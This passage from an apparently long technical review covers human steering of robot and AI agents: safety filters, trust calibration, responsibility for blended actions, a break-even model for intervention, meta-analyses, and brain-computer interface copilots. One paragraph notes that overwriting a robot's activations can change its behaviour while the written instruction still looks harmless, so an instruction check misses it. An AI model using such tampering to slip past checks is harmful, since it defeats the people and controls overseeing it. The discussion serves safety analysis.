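The mathematical guarantee also requires an exact V, which is impossible to compute for such a complex system. Because the network only approximates V, the results weren't safe enough when the program searched all possible commands for the closest one that met the condition. The team therefore restricted the search to 2,000 commands on a line between the driver's input and the safest action. The study doesn't guarantee safety, but it provides valuable evidence of a very low failure rate on one track, in ideal weather and with one opponent.

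Even an exact filter prevents only the failures that someone has defined. It could keep a robot's hand away from a jug, but it wouldn't stop the robot from putting a metal fork in a blender unless someone had defined that as a failure.

### Trust that matches what the system can do

People still have to decide how far to rely on a policy. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

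Relying on automation too much or too little can cause harm. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the potential benefits.

Calibration also depends on how detailed a person's trust is. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "functional specificity" for whether it differs between a system's functions. A well-calibrated user of π0.5 might trust it to grasp a packet but not to find one that has moved. A single trust score would hide this difference, but *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with an overall self-report.

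*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports how users' reliance on AI advice varied with their trust. The more users trusted the AI, the more often they followed wrong advice (over-reliance, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 in different tasks) and the less often they rejected correct advice (under-reliance, −0.90 to −0.74). These correlations compare average behaviour at each trust level, so the link is probably weaker for individual decisions.

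In shared control, over-reliance means going along with a policy that is making a mistake, and under-reliance means opposing one that is doing the right thing. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants were right to oppose the robot when it headed for the wrong object, but those who didn't notice that it had taken over might also have failed to notice a mistake.

People can be well calibrated about one aspect of a system and mistaken about another. The novices who tested Assistron had some reason to trust it less than the joystick, but they were wrong about which was quicker.

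The racing study hints at a longer-term form of over-reliance. Unassisted drivers got faster each session. Both groups with filters were fastest in the middle session, then slowed when they had to drive without help and ended slightly slower than the unassisted group. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they fit Bainbridge's concern that people lose skills, or never develop them, when a machine does the difficult part.

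Explaining the system's decisions may not be enough to improve calibration. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations produced only a small, non-significant improvement, whereas showing the AI's certainty helped significantly. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' stated confidence is often inaccurate and can mislead users. It suggests testing whether estimates based on an agent's measured performance work better.

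### Who is responsible for a shared action

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists how to divide responsibility between people and agents as an open question. Blending makes this question particularly difficult because the executed action may be one that neither chose.

The blending weight α doesn't determine how responsibility is divided. In the earlier example, an α of 0.75 moved the hand 2.5 cm to the right although the person had steered left. Suppose there is a glass 2 cm to the right. The policy alone would have hit it, and so does the blend, but the person's command would have avoided it. It would be wrong to call the person 25% responsible, because they steered away from the glass and the designer's rule gave their command too little weight.

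A useful record would contain both commands, α, any change made by a safety filter and the action the robot executed. Investigators could then calculate what the robot would have done at that moment without the person, without the policy or under another rule. Doing this for a whole task is harder because each movement changes the next observation and therefore the policy's later actions. Investigators would have to simulate the rest of the task, and the person might also have behaved differently.

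Responsibility also depends on whether someone had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. A supervisor who is warned less than a second before a collision has formal authority but little real control. Bainbridge's criticism also applies here, because mostly automatic systems leave operators responsible without enough practice to do the job. In the Austin school bus incident, the assistant gave the wrong answer, but the software accepted it, and the company had designed the system so that one answer could be decisive. Blaming only the assistant would leave those design choices unexamined.

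### Careless and unauthorized users

An effective steering channel also works for people who shouldn't use it. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

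The case for deference assumes that the agent should serve the preferences of the person giving the command, and that this person usually chooses well. In the example with the papers, waiting for someone who always makes the wrong choice is worth 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than switching the robot off. A stranger's command may also be unrelated to what the owner wants.

A sensible precaution is to separate permission to stop a machine from permission to steer it. Anyone standing near a robot arm may need to stop it, and a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time. Steering can direct the arm at something, so access to it needs tighter control. This separation works less well for a truck on a freeway, where an abrupt stop is dangerous.

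Access to activations requires particular care because someone who can overwrite them can change a robot's behaviour while the written instruction remains harmless. A program that checks only the instruction would miss the change. A safety filter after the network would still apply, as would a simple physical limit such as Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving, but both work the same way whether the person steering is the owner or a thief.

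Checking identity solves a different part of the problem, but it takes time. If a robot arm is two seconds from hitting a jug, a person can't enter a password before steering it away. The system therefore has to authorize the person before the task begins, and it may not notice if someone else picks up the joystick halfway through.

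## When human steering improves performance and when it does not

A person steering an agent can make mistakes, so their help improves results only if it prevents more failures than it causes. This gets harder as the agent gets better. A simple model illustrates why, though its numbers are invented and it is not a published result.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agent succeeds alone with probability p. A person who steers it turns a fraction r of its failures into successes, but also turns a fraction s of its successes into failures. Together they succeed with probability:

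J = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

Steering helps if J is greater than p, which means that the person repairs more than they spoil:

(1 − p)r > ps, or p < r / (r + s)

If a person repairs 56% of an agent's failures (r = 0.56) and spoils 3% of its successes (s = 0.03), the break-even point is a success rate of about 95%. An agent with a 60% success rate fails in 400 of 1,000 tasks. The person repairs 224 of these failures and spoils 18 of the 600 successes, so success rises to about 81%. An agent with a 97% success rate fails in only 30 tasks. At the same rates, the person repairs about 17 of these failures but spoils 29 of the 970 successes, so success falls to about 96%.

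The condition also requires r/s to exceed p/(1 − p), so the person has to be more selective when the agent succeeds more often. The person must repair failures at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they spoil successes if the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and at more than about 32 times that rate if it succeeds 97% of the time.

Suppose a person ignores the agent and does every task by hand, succeeding with probability h whether or not the agent would have failed. Then r, the chance of rescuing a task the agent would have failed, is h, and s, the chance of spoiling a task it would have completed, is 1 − h. The break-even point is an agent success rate of h, so taking over everything helps only if the person is better than the agent. The pair can do better than either alone only if the person steps in mainly when the agent is about to fail, or if the agent makes the person's own input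 more effective.

The model treats r as fixed, but people who supervise a reliable machine pay less attention, as the previous section described. If r fell to 0.2, the break-even point would drop to 87%. The model also counts all failures equally. If the person prevents collisions, and the successes they spoil only mean starting again, preventing one failure might be worth ten spoiled successes. With the original r, the break-even point would then rise to 99.5%, so a slightly lower success rate is not always a reason to remove the person.

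### Evidence from decisions with AI advice

The broadest evidence comes from tasks that involve no robots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

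Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better by itself. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

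In the model, p is 0.73 for both tasks, so the difference must come from r and s. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers, or 63%. In the hotel review task, they must have spoiled at least 4 of every 73 right answers, and more if they corrected any wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, greater skill both raises r and lowers s.

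The later Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of studies. It includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone.

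The most encouraging result of the 2024 analysis was that when the person was stronger than the AI, the combination clearly outperformed the person, and so outperformed both. The 2026 analysis gives this result less support, because it found that combinations beat people by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. Having a person who is better than the AI may therefore not guarantee a useful collaboration.

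Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better of the person or AI alone (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues call the newer comparisons exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

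These results don't transfer directly to steering a robot. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from choices between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Someone with a joystick sees the effect of a command almost immediately, which should make mistakes easier to correct. But they have less time to think, and a brief misjudgement can cause a collision because the robot keeps moving.

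### Copilots for brain-computer interfaces

In the hotel and bird experiments, each party can complete the task alone. In some control tasks, neither can do so reliably. The person knows the goal but can't give precise commands, and the agent, which can move precisely, doesn't know the goal. Controlling a cursor or a robot through a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands, is an extreme example.

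*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) used scalp electrodes, which require no surgery but give an unreliable signal. The main experiments had four participants, one paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a copilot for a cursor task with eight targets. Participants had 24 seconds to reach the correct target and hold the cursor there for half a second. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot increased the rate of successful hits 2.1-fold for the uninjured participants and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant.

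In another task, participants guided a robot arm to move blocks onto crosses on a table. The copilot used a camera to find the blocks and crosses. When the participant brought the robot's hand within 2.54 cm of a block or cross, the arm picked up or put down a block automatically. Without the copilot, the paralysed participant failed all 32 attempts to move a single block. With it, they succeeded in 10 of 32. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without the copilot and 63 of 80 with it.

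The review gives a much higher success rate, 93%, for the paralysed participant in a longer task with four blocks. Different rules probably explain much of the gap. An attempt with a single block ended as soon as the participant put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. In the four-block task, the participant could pick up a misplaced block and try again. Lee and colleagues recorded seven runs of this task with this participant, so the 93% would correspond to 26 of 28 blocks.

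The results also come from people whose brain signals suited the system. The team tested two other paralysed people for one day but stopped because the system couldn't clearly distinguish their attempted leg movements. Lee and colleagues note that other movements or mental tasks might have worked for them. The study is good evidence that a copilot can make a weak but usable signal much more useful, though it can't show how many paralysed people would benefit.

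### Comparing the designs

The table lists these results with those from earlier sections, in order of how well people did alone. The gain is the difference, in percentage points, between the pair and the better of the two alone. The brain-computer interface has no figure for the copilot alone, so its gain is over the person alone.

| Study and task | Agent alone | Person alone | Together | Gain | People |
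|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, one block, paralysed participant | – | 0% | 31.3% | +31.3 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues, one block, uninjured participants | – | 31.3% | 78.8% | +47.5 | 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, physical arm, takeover | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | +42.9 | 13 |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation, agreement weighting | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | +31.0 | 14 |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation, equal blending | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 0 | 14 |
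| Zhou and colleagues, CALVIN, agreement weighting | 91.3% | 86.8% | 94.9% | +3.6 | 1 expert |
| Ou and colleagues, web tasks with GPT-4o | 48% | 89% | 95% | +6 | 3 authors |
| Ou and colleagues, web tasks with Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 89% | 81% | −8 | 3 authors |
| Li and colleagues, driving with PPO and Policy Dissection | 75% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5 |
| Song and colleagues, table rearrangement with Assistron | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% | −5.0 | 17 |
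| Zhou and colleagues, LIBERO-PRO, three rules | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6–97.4% | −6.2 to −1.4 | 1 expert |
| Zhou and colleagues, physical arm, agreement weighting | 26.7% | 100% | 98.3% | −1.7 | 1 expert |

All the large gains are in tasks where people working alone succeeded less than half the time. Where they succeeded at least 86% of the time, the change in success rate with assistance ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 6. The small gains are partly unavoidable, since someone who already succeeds 98.8% of the time can gain at most 1.2 points. In the wheelchair experiments, too, assistance helped much less with the joystick than with the two harder interfaces.

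In this table, whether the person or the agent performs better alone does not predict the gain. The person did better in every row that has both figures except CALVIN, yet the results range from −8 to +42.9. The method also affects the gain. With the same participants, tasks and policy, agreement weighting gained 31 points, while equal blending gained nothing.

A policy that almost always fails by itself can still be very useful to the person steering it. In Zhou and colleagues' user study, π0.5 alone succeeded in 8.3% of simulated trials and people alone succeeded in 44%, but together they succeeded in 75% with agreement weighting. The policy must have helped with parts of the movement, even though it could rarely finish the task.

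The "Person alone" results reflect the interface and the time limit as well as the person's ability. The CALVIN row uses the test with the tripled time limit. Under the standard limit, the same expert would look much weaker than the policy.

Sharing control can also save time, which success rates don't measure. On LIBERO-PRO, it lowered the expert's success rate slightly but cut the time of successful trials by more than two-thirds. Whether the time saved is worth the extra failures depends on how bad a failure is, since dropping a full mug of coffee is worse than dropping a packet of cream cheese.

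### What the experiments miss

Most of these experiments are poor measures of s, the share of successes that people spoil, because the researchers chose tasks at which the agent usually fails. Raising s from 0 to 20% lowers joint success by only 1.7 percentage points if p is 8.3%, but by 19.4 points if p is 97%. Tang and colleagues likewise tested Flow Reversal Steering on simulated tasks at which π0.5 had succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Such tests are a reasonable way to find out whether steering can rescue a policy, but they can't show whether it harms one that is working well.

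The CALVIN test comes closest to answering that question, but its averages fit several explanations. The expert could have raised the success rate from 91.3% to 94.9% by repairing 41% of the failures and spoiling no successes, or by repairing 72% of the failures and spoiling 3% of the successes. To tell these apart, researchers could run each task in simulation with and without a person, from the same starting scene. A task that the agent completes alone but fails with the person would be a possible spoiled success. The researchers would have to repeat each scene several times, because a policy that starts from random noise may not give the same result twice.

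Small samples make it harder to tell whether steering helps. If the agent succeeds in 97% of runs and the person repairs 56% of its failures, steering breaks even when s, the share of otherwise successful runs that the person spoils, is about 1.7%. To be fairly confident that s is below 1.7%, researchers would need to see roughly 170 otherwise successful runs with none spoiled. The 30 sequences in the CALVIN test contain up to 150 subtasks, but these came from one expert and were not independent, since a mistake in one could affect the next.

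Experts also make steering look easier than it would be for most users. On LIBERO-PRO, an expert gave input on 10.8% to 30.0% of steps, depending on the task and the rule. Participants in the user study worked on two LIBERO-PRO tasks and gave input 32% to 47% of the time on average. The tasks were not all the same, so skill may not explain the whole difference. In the web tests, the operators had designed the system, so they presumably knew when the agent was likely to go wrong.

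Intervention rates leave out the time people spend watching. On CALVIN, the robot took an average of 112 control steps with shared control (3.7 seconds at 30 steps a second) and 485 with teleoperation under the longer limit (16.2 seconds). The expert gave input on 13.7% of the shared-control steps, or for about half a second. Shared control saved 97% of the expert's time if only that input is counted, but 77% if the expert had to watch throughout.

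That is still much less attention than teleoperation takes, but π0.5 needed none by itself. Steering took up to 3.7 seconds of the expert's attention per subtask and raised success by 3.6 percentage points over π0.5 alone. This might be worthwhile for a few difficult tasks, but it would mean that one person could supervise only one robot at a time. A study could measure the demand on attention directly by giving people other work to do while they steer and recording how much of it they finish.

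### When people choose control over speed

Users may not want a system that improves performance, even when the gain is well measured. In Javdani and colleagues' first user study, hindsight optimization was faster than blending but not clearly more popular. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* cites work on assistive robots in which more autonomy reliably improved success and efficiency but weakened people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their own actions. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that a highly autonomous system can outperform direct brain control while users still prefer more control.

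*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) let people choose the balance between their own control and the robot's. Thirteen uninjured people and four with spinal cord injuries used a joystick to move a robot arm towards objects they would grasp or scoop from. The system blended their commands with the robot's, and the robot's share rose with its confidence about the goal. Three settings determined how confident the robot had to be before it helped, when its share stopped rising, and how large that share could become.

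Participants first tried the arm without assistance and with three preset levels of assistance. They then asked for changes, using phrases such as "more" or "a little less", and an operator adjusted the settings until they were satisfied. This took ten minutes on average. Each person did this for two tasks, which gave 34 rounds in total.

In seven of 34 rounds, people were slower with their chosen settings than with the maximum assistance they had already tried. In 14, they had to switch joystick modes more often. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not simply trying to minimize time or effort. But the researchers counted a round as slower if the difference was at least one standard error, which is a weak threshold with three trials per setting. Even if the two settings were equally fast, chance would probably produce such a difference in about five to eight rounds.

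The changes between the two tasks are stronger evidence. Uninjured participants reduced the assistance when they customized it again (p = 0.006), although they became slower. Participants with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020), became faster and switched modes less often. So the people in this study who gave up performance for control were mainly those who needed help least. The man with quadriplegia who tested SAPS at home preferred teleoperation, but he was unusually skilled with robot arms. Four injured participants in one study and one in the other are too few to show what most disabled users would choose.

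Gopinath and colleagues also found that injured and uninjured people differed significantly in speed without assistance and at the minimum and maximum levels, but not with custom settings (p = 0.096). They describe the groups as statistically equivalent, which goes too far, because a real difference could easily go undetected with only four people in one group. The gap also narrowed partly because the uninjured participants slowed down. Still, the result is a good reason to let people adjust the assistance, since a fixed level would have been too high for some and too low for others.

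In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, the fully autonomous robot was the fastest but ignored which bite people wanted, which is one reason to doubt that more autonomy is always better. *Independence in the Home* (2023), about a wearable interface that lets a person with quadriplegia control a mobile robot, cites a study of robot-assisted feeding titled *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*

Complete manual control can also be very slow. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* describes an interview by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with an expert user of a wheelchair-mounted arm, who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. It also cites Herlant and colleagues' finding that people spent 17.4% of task time switching between control modes. The trials in Gopinath and colleagues' study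 lasted less than two minutes. Someone who gives up a few seconds to keep control of a robot arm in a laboratory may decide differently when manual control takes 45 minutes.
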